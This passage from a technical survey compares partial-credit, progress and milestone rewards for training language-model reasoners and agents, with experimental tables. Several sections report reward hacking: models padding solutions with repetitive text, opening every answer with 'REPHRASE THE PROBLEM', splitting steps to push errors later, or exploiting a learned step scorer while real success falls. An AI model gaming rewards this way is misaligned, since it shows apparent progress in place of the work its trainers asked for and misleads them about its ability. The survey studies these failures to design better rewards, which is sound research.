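| Expands an expression needlessly | 0.5 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Total | | 3 | +0.2 |

With a reward for correctness, restating the question a second time would earn a fourth point. Ten true remarks with no answer earn 10, while a solution that needs only three steps earns 3 plus the reward for the answer. The model therefore earns the most by writing true statements for as long as it can, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles. Rewards for progress add up to the final chance of success minus the initial one, so repetition adds nothing.

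Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of behaviour in *Linking Process to Outcome* when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reward model scores alone, without checking its final answers. With two reward models that score steps, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the outputs became long and almost entirely repetitive. The argument about idle steps predicts this, although a learned reward model may also just misjudge repetitive text.

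The proposed reward for a step is $\log(1 - h)$, where $h$ is the estimated probability that the step goes fatally wrong, given that the earlier steps were sound. This is never positive, so padding a solution with extra steps can't increase its total reward. The model trained this way solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition. The models trained with the two other reward models solved 3 and 4, and one trained on checked final answers solved 9.

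This reward measures only lost progress, so the useful substitution and the restated question would both earn about zero. A response that stops before making any mistake would also avoid a penalty, unless the reward model has learned to treat a missing answer as a mistake.

### A second model to measure progress

The proposal to reward progress in its present form comes from Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*. They define the progress of a step as its advantage under a second model, which they call the prover:

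$$A^\mu(s, a) = Q^\mu(s, a) - V^\mu(s)$$

Here $s$ is the problem and the steps written so far, and $a$ is the next step. $V^\mu(s)$ is the chance that the prover $\mu$ reaches the right answer from $s$, and $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is its chance after step $a$ is added. In training, each step gets the weight $Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$, where $\pi$ is the policy being trained and $\alpha$ sets how strongly progress counts.

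The prover has to differ from the policy because outcome-only training already reinforces, on average, the steps that raise the policy's own chance of success. Using the policy as its own prover would only make the same update larger. A very capable prover doesn't help either, because if it can solve the problem from any starting point, no step changes its chance of success much and every advantage is close to zero.

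One way to get a prover of medium strength is to let the policy make $K$ attempts from each point and count a success if any of them is correct. Its chance of success is then

$$Q^\mu(s,a) = 1 - \big(1 - Q^\pi(s,a)\big)^K$$

A policy a tenth as likely to succeed as the one in the example would have chances of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.05 after the three steps. With $K = 4$, the prover's chances would be about 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19, so the useful substitution would earn +0.10 instead of +0.03. For the original policy, $K = 32$ would raise all three of the prover's chances above 0.999, leaving almost no difference between them.

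Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one idealised update improves the policy. The bound rises with the variation in the prover's advantages across the steps the policy might write, and it falls when the prover and the policy disagree about which steps are good. The bound does not require the prover to be the better model. In one search experiment, a 9-billion-parameter prover guided a 27-billion-parameter model better than the larger model guided itself.

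Earlier automated step rewards had typically added only one or two points of accuracy in reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, using a separate model to predict the prover's advantages. Both models became more than 7 points more accurate than when trained with a reward model that scored only the outcome, and training was about six times as sample-efficient. The 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning was the best prover for both.

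Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success instead of the change in it. In the example, restating the question would then earn 0.3 instead of nothing. The model learned to begin every solution with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Answering correctly would have earned more, but training never reached that higher reward, and they describe the result as a local optimum.

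In theory, the two rewards should produce the same update, because they differ by the same amount for every step the model could write next. In practice, training uses only a few sampled steps, so the subtraction acts as a baseline and greatly reduces the noise. Training with two rewards that favour the same policy can therefore produce different results.

A policy can't gain from this kind of progress reward by stopping early. If it stops when the chance of success is 0.6 and gives no answer, the chance drops to zero and the last step gets a reward of −0.6. Over a whole failed attempt, the progress rewards always add up to the negative of the initial chance of success, as they would under potential-based shaping. The policy can still learn from a failed attempt because the update weights each step by its own progress, so the useful substitution keeps its +0.3.

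That weighting has a drawback, because what helps the prover may not help the policy. Turning a geometry problem into an integral is progress for a prover that is good at integrals, but it could lead the policy to a dead end. The theorem about potential-based shaping therefore doesn't apply, and the best policy under the combined reward could differ from the best one under outcome-only reward.

### Problems that no continuation solves

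If no continuation succeeds, the chance of success is zero both before and after a step, so even a decisive step gets no reward. Allowing more attempts doesn't help, since $1 - (1-0)^K$ is zero for every $K$. In practice, the reward can also be zero when success is possible but rare, because the chances are estimated from samples, which may all fail. Progress measured this way is therefore least informative on the problems where outcome-only reward is also uninformative, unless a suitable stronger prover is available.

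A written solution can replace the prover. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* uses a language model to break a reference solution into reasoning points, intermediate results that later steps can use without deriving them again. In one puzzle, the task is to find the number of public high schools in a fictional town. The nine points include that the town has $x + 8$ schools in total, that the given total is 11, and that $x = 3$.

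A judge model reads the attempt up to the end of each segment and counts the points reached so far. With $n$ points in the reference solution, the count for a partial attempt $s$ is

$$\phi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(\text{point } i \text{ reached in } s)$$

and each segment earns the increase in $\phi$. If the count is 2, 5, 5 and 6 after four segments, they earn 2, 3, 0 and 1. Repeating a point earns nothing. A wrong turn costs nothing either, since the count never falls.

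An attempt may also reach the answer by a different route that skips most of the points. Without a further rule, it would score lower than an attempt that reached eight of the nine points but never finished. The method therefore gives credit for any point that later results have made unnecessary, a rule called shortcutting, so an attempt that reaches the final answer gets credit for all nine.

With this rule, an attempt's rewards add up to the value of $\phi$ at its end. This value is at most $n$, and it equals $n$ only if the attempt reaches the answer. This implies Proposition 4.1, which states that if some policy reaches the answer with probability 1, point rewards and outcome-only reward have the same optimal policies.

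Unlike potential-based shaping, the method lets failed attempts keep their points, so a policy that can't succeed reliably may score higher by stopping at partial progress than by attempting a full solution. Suppose one approach always stops at eight of ten points, while another gets all ten when it succeeds but only two when it fails. The second needs a 75% success rate to match the first's average score, as in the ten-test programming problem. Scaling the points to a maximum of 1 and adding 1 for a correct answer would lower the required rate to 33%.

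### What point rewards achieved

One argument for point rewards is that they make the gradient less noisy. Suppose a task has $n$ points, and the model reaches each with the same probability $p$ once it has reached that point's prerequisites. With outcome-only reward, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio shrinks in proportion to $p^{n/2}$. For $p = 0.5$, going from 8 points to 24 makes the ratio 256 times smaller. If the reward for the whole attempt is the fraction of points reached, the ratio shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ under some further conditions, so the same increase in points reduces it by a factor of about 1.7. With separate rewards for each turn, the ratio stays roughly constant when every point depends on the one before, and grows when the points are independent.

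The experiments on GSM-Infinite, which generates word problems of adjustable length, only partly fit this. They used Qwen3-1.7B, and the columns give the number of operations a problem needs.

| Training reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome-only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
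| Share of points, whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points gained in each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Segment rewards had a clear advantage on the longer problems but not on the shortest ones. Rewarding correct segments halved the success rate on the shortest problems, even though this reward also included the outcome. However, the comparison doesn't cleanly test correctness against progress, because the correctness judge evaluated each segment without the ones before it.

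All the point rewards in the table also included a reward for the correct answer. The proposition guarantees that points alone have the right optimum, but in a run without the answer reward, the model solved only 6.3% of the longest problems, slightly more than before training, compared with 19.1% with both rewards. According to *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, the outcome reward speeds up training by teaching the model to format its answer and give it before running out of tokens. Longer training on points alone might therefore have narrowed the gap.

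On much harder problems, points did help where outcome-only reward could not. Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on 382 competition-style problems that the untrained model had failed in all 16 attempts. It had a limit of about 4,000 tokens in training and about 16,000 in testing.

| Training, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Outcome-only | 0.4% | 2.3% |
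| Part of the reference solution in some prompts | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Points without shortcutting | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Points with shortcutting | 3.5% | 14.8% |

With so few tokens, the model almost never finished a solution, so the proposition's assumption did not hold. The best it could do was collect points until it ran out of tokens. This was useful because a model that had learned to make a good start could sometimes finish when given more tokens. Training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens gave similar accuracy (3.9% and 12.5%), but the model began to guess the answer early and stop, probably because a guess was occasionally correct and a full solution rarely fit within the limit.

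Shortcutting made little difference at the longer limit, where the version without it scored 4.1% and 11.7%. One reason may be that these runs used a weaker form of shortcutting than the proposition requires. The instructions for building the dependency graphs told the language model not to let a final answer make specific derivations redundant, so a correct solution by an unusual route could earn less than full marks.

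Points help less on problems the model can already solve fairly often. Trained on such problems, Qwen3-4B scored 45.9% on held-out ones with points and 44.1% with ordinary GRPO. With points, it did worse on the 2025 AIME (53.5% against 56.0%) and better on another competition, HMMT (37.9% against 35.4%).

### Rewarding the steps before the first error

Reference solutions aren't always available. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need them, which rewards the part of a failed attempt before its first mistake. Of 3,000 failed attempts by Qwen3-4B-Base, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and on average 34% of the steps came before it.

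They also tested whether these openings were worth saving. For 8 of 30 AIME problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but then solved the problem at least once when continuing from the correct part of a failed attempt. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 32 continuations from each of up to 32 openings gave the model up to 1,024 further tries. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 tries, but only a 3% chance in 32.

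Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), uses a process reward model only to locate the first error. Each token $t$ of attempt $i$ then gets a value:

$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the attempt is correct} \\ 0.5 & \text{if it is incorrect and } t \text{ is in the rewarded prefix} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

VPPO averages these values within each attempt and subtracts the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. If all eight attempts in a group fail and the rewarded prefix makes up 34% of each, the mean is 0.17. Tokens in the prefix then get +0.33 and later ones get −0.17. An outcome-only reward would give no gradient for this group.

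The reward model has to find the first error reliably. On a benchmark where the first errors are known, it placed the error too late in 7.3% of failed attempts, which would reward some wrong steps, and too early in 25%, which would only withhold some credit.

VPPO still rewards correctness, so idle steps earn credit if they come before the first error. The value stays at 0.5 however many steps there are, but a longer correct prefix means more tokens with a positive advantage. In an early version, the model learned to split the step containing its mistake into many small ones, so that more of the text came before the error. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues stopped rewarding the last tokens of the prefix, as many as the question contains, and the number of steps dropped substantially. They acknowledge that this cut-off won't suit every task. It also trims only the end, so an opening that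 merely restates the question can still earn credit.

Under VPPO, a model gains nothing by stopping early if every step so far is correct, because a failed attempt gets zero reward when the reward model finds no error in it. Writing three correct steps and then guessing wrongly does earn credit for those steps, but continuing properly from them doesn't risk that credit, so it is worthwhile if it has any chance of success. The danger is that VPPO can favor safe openings over ambitious ones. An ambitious method that tends to go wrong at its first step earns nothing when it fails, so it has to succeed more than half the time to beat a safe opening that always earns 0.5.

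As with point rewards, a policy that always answers correctly is optimal, provided the model can learn one. Liu and colleagues also prove bounds on how many samples training needs to find a near-optimal policy. In a simplified tree of reasoning steps with $H$ layers and few correct paths, outcome-only reward needs at least about $2^H/H$ samples on average, while the prefix reward needs at most about $H$. For 20 layers, that is roughly 52,000 samples against 20, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

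The measured gains were much smaller. The table shows average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Training reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Average step score, mixed with the outcome | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Higher for a larger share of steps before the first error | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

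For all three models, averaging the step scores did worse than ignoring them. The reward based on the share of correct steps gave every token in an attempt the same credit, and it beat outcome-only reward for just one model, and only slightly. VPPO used similar information to separate the good part of an attempt from the bad part, and it did best for all three.

VPPO also raised pass@128 on AIME problems by 2.5 to 6.6 points over outcome-only reward, whereas pass-rate reward lowered pass@16 in the programming experiments by Li and colleagues. The tasks and models differ, but only VPPO can keep a promising start and discourage just what follows the mistake.

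## Milestone rewards in training agents for long tasks

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* assumes that later steps never reduce progress. This suits mathematics, where a proved lemma stays proved even if the solution later goes wrong. The assumption often fails for an agent that works on files, websites or a simulated household over many turns. A command can delete a working program, or an edit can break tests that previously passed. The agent can also end the task early, so it may have to choose between submitting partial work and risking it by trying to finish.

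### Banked credit and final-state scoring

Suppose a task gives a reward of 0.15 for each of four milestones and another 0.4 for completion. An agent that has reached all four milestones can stop with 0.6 or attempt the last step. If the attempt succeeds, the agent earns 1. If it fails, it damages the earlier work and leaves the agent with 0.2 on average.

The reward for a failed attempt depends on when the developer counts the milestones. Final-state scoring counts only milestones that still hold at the end. Banked credit lets the agent keep what it earned when it first reached each milestone.

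| Scoring | Stop | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails | Attempt pays if its success rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Banked | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0% |

If the attempt succeeds with probability $p$, its average reward under final-state scoring is $p + 0.2(1-p)$, so the break-even rule for partial work applies again. With banked credit, the average is $0.6 + 0.4p$, so a failed attempt loses no reward. A penalty for each turn would restore a minimum success rate. If the extra turns reduced the reward by 0.04 in total, the attempt would have to succeed more than 10% of the time to be worthwhile.

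The drawback of banked credit is that the agent no longer has a reason to protect its work. A careful agent and a reckless one receive the same average reward if they succeed equally often, even if the reckless one leaves the user with nothing when it fails. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) recommends repeated checkpoints, which show whether progress continues, stalls or is lost. Comparing the best checkpoint with the last would reveal damage that a banked total hides. The developer must also reward each milestone only once, so that the agent can't gain more by undoing and repeating it.

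Another option is to reward each turn with the change in the score. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. During training, the system writes a provisional answer after every search, and the reward for that turn is the change in F1, which measures the answer's word overlap with the correct one. A search that makes the answer worse gets a negative reward, and ending the search gets 0. The rewards add up to the final F1 minus the initial F1, so this is final-state scoring spread over the turns. If the current answer scores 0.6 and another search would bring it to either 1 or 0.2, the threshold is again 50%, meaning the search raises the expected reward only if the chance of reaching 1 is higher than that.

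Rewarding the agent in stages raised its scores. When Chen and colleagues instead trained every turn on the final F1, the average score fell by 15.2 points on questions that combine several facts and by 3.9 points on simpler ones. Both versions used the same graded measure, so the drop came from how the reward was spread over the turns.

### A turn reward that rose while success fell

Most of the experiments below use ALFWorld, WebShop, or both. ALFWorld consists of text-based household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated shopping site and buys a product. WebShop gives a graded score for how well the purchase matches the request, and researchers also report the share of tasks with a full match.

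In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of turn rewards rising while success falls. They trained a separate language model to score each step, so that the scores for an attempt add up to a prediction of its final reward. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in WebShop with GRPO on these scores alone. The average score rose steadily, but the success rate rose at first and then fell.

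The score in this case measured the wrong thing. The agent learned to produce behaviour that the scoring model rated too highly, much as the mathematics models trained on step scores learned to repeat themselves. The agent had no milestone rewards to collect and no reliable partial result to settle for.

To address this, RSPO uses the scores only for exploration. A copy of the agent trains on them for three updates and then collects attempts. The main agent trains on its own attempts and the copy's best ones, using their real outcomes as rewards. The copy's attempts make up an eighth of the main agent's data. With GRPO, this raised the success rate from 65.1% to 70.6% in WebShop and from 69.0% to 74.7% in ALFWorld.

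To check whether the step scores mattered, Liu and colleagues also trained the copy on outcomes, which gave 64.1% in WebShop. Replaying the main agent's own past attempts gave 57.0%. Results varied by four to six points across three seeds, so the evidence for the step scores is only suggestive. The agents did explore differently. Late in training, a count of repeated states was 1,167 for ordinary GRPO and 623 for RSPO, so an agent trained only on outcomes can also get stuck in a narrow set of behaviours.

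### Milestones that raised success

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues for explicit milestones because agents often fall into unproductive loops or commit to poor routes. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, BEACON, in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*. BEACON splits each attempt at events such as picking up an object or finishing heating it. Every action in a segment that ends in a milestone receives a reward, with larger rewards for actions closer to the milestone, and the reward stands even if the agent later fails. BEACON compares these rewards between attempts that reached the same milestone and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage for the final outcome.

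The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| BEACON | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| BEACON with milestones at random points | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| BEACON without the outcome term | 23.4% | 67.9% |

Milestone rewards helped most on long ALFWorld tasks, where the success rate rose from 53.5% to 92.9%. Random milestones hardly helped, so the benefit depended on choosing meaningful events.

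Late in training, 13% of attempts with BEACON reached a milestone but failed the task, compared with 39% with GRPO. This suggests that BEACON did not teach the agent to settle for milestones. In WebShop, the graded score rose by 10.3 points and full success by 18.8, so the agent wasn't just buying more products that nearly matched.

The 23.4% result in the last row is these studies' closest example of an agent that collects milestones but fails the task. Wang and colleagues explain that milestone credit alone can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. In WebShop, where milestones follow the path to a purchase more closely, the agent outperformed GRPO with the same change.

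But the collapse could also have come from how the milestone term is calculated. The term subtracts the average reward among attempts that reached the same milestone, so it favours reaching a milestone quickly but gives no overall credit for reaching it instead of missing it. Without the outcome term, nothing in the update separated successful attempts from failed ones. Wang and colleagues report only the success rate for this run, so it is unclear whether the agent reached many milestones, stopped early or did neither.

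Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, trained agents that operate a phone. Their method, ADMIRE, uses a language model to extract milestones from successful attempts and updates them when the agent finds a better route. The agent must reach the milestones in order, and each one still counts after the agent moves on. In a failed attempt, every step gets a base credit equal to the share of milestones reached, plus a bonus if that step reaches one. If the attempt reached four of five milestones, even the action that ruined it gets a base credit of 0.8, before the developer's weighting.

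Even with this crude rule, Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with ADMIRE completed 44.0% of the phone tasks in the AndroidWorld test set, compared with 39.7% after outcome-only training and 36.2% after training on a model's scores for each step. Removing the base credit from failed attempts reduced performance more than any other change to the reward. On the hardest tasks, outcome-only training lowered success from 14.3% to 9.5% and ADMIRE raised it to 19.0%, but these figures probably represent three, two and four tasks out of 21.

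### Useful actions in failed attempts

Much of the work on turn rewards addresses a credit assignment problem in which GRPO penalizes good early actions for later mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' ALFWorld runs with GRPO, some actions received a positive advantage in one attempt and a negative one in another, although the agent had taken them in the same state. The share of such actions peaked at over 40%.

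*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun et al., 2026) describes two failed attempts to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. Both agents reach the closed cabinet. One opens it but later wanders off to a countertop, while the other issues a command to go to the cabinet, where it already is. Credit based on each attempt's own outcome is the same for opening the cabinet and for the useless command, because both attempts failed.

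PGPO instead estimates a state's value by averaging the returns from that state over all the attempts in the group that passed through it. It uses this average as the state's potential and rewards each action with the resulting change in potential. If the average return is 0.4 when the cabinet is closed and 0.7 once it is open, opening it is rewarded with +0.3, even in an attempt that fails. Closing it again would get −0.3, so PGPO penalises lost progress, which banked credit would not. PGPO then standardises these values among actions from the same state and adds them to another advantage, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping no longer applies.

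The ablation used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in ALFWorld.

| Training signal | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 70.1% |
| Outcomes compared between actions from the same state | 89.7% | 83.7% |
| Potential differences alone | 80.3% | 74.4% |
| Both, with a fixed weight | 87.6% | 84.6% |
| Both, with less weight on potentials as success rises (PGPO) | 93.0% | 88.7% |

Potential differences helped only as a supplement, and on familiar tasks they helped only with the adjustable weight. That weight is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the fraction of the group's attempts that solve the task. It is therefore greatest when every attempt fails, but all the potentials are then zero, and so are their differences.

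*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for milestones among the states that successful attempts pass through. The paper's baseline, GraphGPO, gives an action more credit when the resulting state is fewer steps from a successful end. In WebShop, this gives the same credit to 72.7% of pairs of actions taken from the same state, so the agent often can't learn which is better.

Adding milestones didn't fix this automatically. An agent may pass through a state on the way to success without that state having helped.

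| Training | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| With equally weighted milestones | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Weighted by how strongly they predict success | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Also checked for local progress (MileGPO) | 94.6% | 78.6% |

The WebShop difference between the first two rows is within the noise. This study and the PGPO study also averaged results over evaluation seeds, which doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

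MileGPO rewards movement towards a milestone but doesn't penalize movement away from it, which could in principle encourage loops like the bicycle agent's. It reduces this incentive by comparing each action only with others taken from the same state and by also rewarding the outcome. Its high success rates suggest that such loops weren't common.

The PGPO and MileGPO studies are evidence of poor credit assignment in ordinary training, but neither shows that an agent had learned to prefer safe partial results. Both methods derive their positive credit from successful attempts in the current group, so they can't provide any on a task that no attempt solves. BEACON can still provide credit on such a task because it detects milestones directly from events in the environment.

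### Better recovery without better individual steps

Rewarding every turn assumes that good attempts consist of good turns. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on agents rewarded only for the final outcome. In DeepCoder-MT, an agent has up to ten turns to write and correct a program, and the tests can score its code at every turn. During training with GRPO, the average reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while the average pass rate at individual turns fell by 0.097.

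This is the reverse of a partial-credit plateau. The agent got better at the whole task while its average partial score fell, so rewarding each turn's pass rate would have worked against some of the changes that training made.

Zhu and colleagues then put Qwen3-4B in the same states before and after training. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT states and 42.8% of states in FrozenLake, a grid game. But when they inserted a mistake into the previous turn, it chose the better action in 67.3% and 65.7% of cases, respectively. From those states, it solved 38.5% of the DeepCoder-MT tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model.

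In the four-milestone example, suppose each attempt at the last step succeeds 30% of the time. Under final-state scoring, a single attempt isn't worthwhile. But if the agent can repair the damage from a failed first attempt and try once more, its chance of success is 51%, just above the threshold. Training an agent to recover could therefore make the last step worth attempting, despite the risk to partial work, without any change to the reward.

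The benefit depends on having enough turns. With the full ten turns in DeepCoder-MT, GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's pass@8 from 48.3% to 59.0%. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model scored 29.2%, down from 34.0% before training.

Accurate step rewards reduced this weakness in FrozenLake, where a computer can calculate the exact value of every move. On a tool-use benchmark, where no such values exist, two methods with denser signals did about as well as GRPO when turns were scarce. Zhu and colleagues made a simpler change that worked more widely. They varied the turn limit during training and told the agent how many turns remained, while still rewarding only the outcome. Pass@8 in DeepCoder-MT rose to 38.1% with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with all of them, and the quality of individual turns no longer declined.

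## The view that partial credit is a bridge to outcome-only reward

Most of the problems described so far come from keeping partial credit for a whole training run. A developer who needs it only to get the first full solutions could switch to outcome-only reward once they appear. Outcome-only reward would then have successes to reinforce, and partial solutions would no longer earn anything. This works only if the model starts producing full solutions before partial credit trains it to produce only partial ones. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists two such methods, one that starts by rewarding the share of tests passed and one that starts by rewarding similarity to an expert's steps.

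### From almost no solutions to almost all

The best evidence for this view comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark, DELTA, consists of families of generated programming problems. One group of families uses the rules of Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. One kind of component removes a colour from the front of the tape, and another adds a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing these factories, so a model could not have seen solutions in it before.

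In the HAS family, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A factory that rejects every robot still earns some partial credit, because it passes every test in which the pattern is missing. But Qwen3-4B-Instruct found no full solutions, even with 128 attempts per problem.

Sun and colleagues trained it on 742 HAS problems with GRPO, using 16 rollouts for each of 48 problems per step.

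| Training reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Outcome-only from the start | No progress |
| Pass rate throughout | Levelled off after about 100 steps, with a full-pass rate below 0.01% |
| Pass rate, then outcome-only | About 450 steps with a full-pass rate below 1%, then a jump to nearly 100% |

Each step has 768 rollouts, so a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts produces a full solution about every 13 steps. After the switch to outcome-only reward, only groups with a full solution change the model. Under pass-rate reward, the update from a lone success would be diluted by updates from hundreds of groups that reinforce partial solutions. This probably explains why removing partial credit helped even though the model still almost never succeeded.

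Training Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different developer, on HAS produced the same flat stretch and jump. They also appeared without partial credit on BouncingSim, a set of problems about simulating bouncing balls. Qwen3-4B-Instruct could already solve a few of the basic ones, and outcome-only reward raised its full-pass rate to about 70%, mostly around step 200. Partial credit therefore isn't what produces the jump, but on HAS it seems to have supplied the first few successes.

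Partial credit can also help when successes are rare but not absent. In the REGEX family, which asks for more general tape patterns, the model started with a small but nonzero success rate. A 100-step warm-up with pass-rate rewards made later training faster and steadier than training with outcome-only reward from the start.

Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the flat stretch. When a problem came up again, they added as many as three earlier successful programs to its group. The jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final success rate. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue also made the jump come earlier, but training became less stable.

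### When the warm-up finds nothing

The warm-up failed on PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family. The pass rate rose a little and levelled off, while the full-pass rate stayed at zero. Switching to outcome-only reward at that point would have stopped training.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found the same barrier on a graph-search task. They tested several methods, including ones with denser rewards, and none worked if the starting model never produced a correct answer. Adding easier problems to the training set worked without any change to the algorithm.

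Training on easier problems is also an alternative to partial credit in Manufactoria, but the choice of problems matters. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on basic problem families, then on either REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS. In COMPR, the factory must read the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. REGEX and COMPR are about equally difficult, but only REGEX led to near-complete success on HAS, probably because REGEX and HAS both involve finding patterns in a tape. A developer may not have a suitable family of easier problems, but can compute a pass rate for any problem with several tests.

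The same consideration may explain why partial credit itself works on some families and not others. In Shang and colleagues' simplified model, reinforcing a partial solution helps when it is similar enough to the full one. A factory that recognises the first half of a pattern is a plausible step towards one that recognises all of it, whereas a factory that rejects everything is not.

### Rewarding the steps of one mathematics problem

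Clay and colleagues studied step rewards on a single problem from the 2025 AIME. The task is to find how many pairs of integers $x$ and $y$ between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x + 2y)(4x - 3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, but both counts include the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 117 rather than 118.

Another language model judged whether each solution reached five milestones:

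| Milestone | Reward |
|---|---|
| Sets up a valid method | 0.05 |
| Finds the relationships between $x$ and $y$ | 0.05 |
| Applies the limits of −100 and 100 | 0.10 |
| Counts the pairs correctly in at least one case | 0.15 |
| Subtracts the duplicate at (0, 0) | 0.25 |

A correct answer earned 1 regardless of the milestones, and the near miss of 118 earned 0.6. Repeating steps or not giving a final answer incurred a penalty.

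Three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained in the experiment: the original model, one that had already had some training on the correct answer, and one that had already been trained to avoid it. The table gives the share of 128 attempts that were correct.

| Starting model | Before | Outcome-only reward | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained on the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
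| Trained to avoid the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Step rewards made a large difference when the model started with a 3.9% success rate and almost none when it started at 26.6%. This fits the idea that partial credit is useful mainly until successes are common. But Clay and colleagues trained and tested on the same problem, with milestones written for it, so the result provides little evidence about how well such training would carry over to other problems. They also kept the step rewards throughout, so they didn't test whether phasing them out would help.

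The third model shows how partial credit can fail as a bridge. Its average reward climbed to about 0.6 without a single correct answer, a clear partial-credit plateau. Reaching all five milestones earns 0.6, but so does answering 118, so we can't tell from the average what the model was doing. In either case, outcome-only reward would have had no correct answers to reinforce.

Clay and colleagues made the rewards grow from step to step because they expected equal rewards to create a local optimum. With 0.15 per step, a model that stopped after three steps would earn 0.45, which might be enough to keep it there. Under their scheme it earns 0.20. They give this as a reason for the design, not as an experimental result, and the break-even rule doesn't fully support their reasoning. A solution keeps its milestone rewards even if the final answer is wrong, so a model loses no reward by continuing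 unless that leads to a penalty. Larger rewards for later steps could still help by making rare progress stand out more from common early steps.

Clay and colleagues' experiments with the film quotation show that leaving partial credit in place can limit a model's final success rate. The partial reward was based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the quotation. Qwen3-1.7B started with a success rate of 0.48%. After training with this reward, it produced the exact quotation in 48.8% of attempts, compared with 10.0% for the sparse reward. When they first taught the model the quotation, raising its initial rate to 14%, the sparse reward did better and reached 98.7%.

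This is probably because a near miss earned almost the full reward. The target has 68 characters and omits the apostrophe in "you're". A model that includes the apostrophe gets about 0.986 from the edit-distance reward and nothing from the sparse one. The edit-distance reward didn't help Qwen3-8B either; its success rate stayed at zero.

### Ways to phase out partial credit

Annealing reduces the weight of partial credit during training until only the outcome counts. If $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the reward for a program can be

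$$R_\lambda = \lambda R_{\text{outcome}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{pass}}$$

A full solution always earns 1, while a partial solution earns its pass rate multiplied by $1-\lambda$. The break-even rule, with $c$ for the safe program's score and $b$ for a failed attempt's, becomes

$$p > \frac{(1-\lambda)(c-b)}{1-(1-\lambda)b}$$

In the ten-test problem, $c$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.2. The last column of the table is based on the earlier group of sixteen rollouts. Eight of those used the simple method, and eight tried the fast algorithm, one successfully.

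| $\lambda$ | Break-even success rate | Combined GRPO advantage of the eight fast attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | −6.4 |
| 0.5 | 33% | −3.3 |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 6% | +1.1 |
| 1 | 0% | +2.1 |

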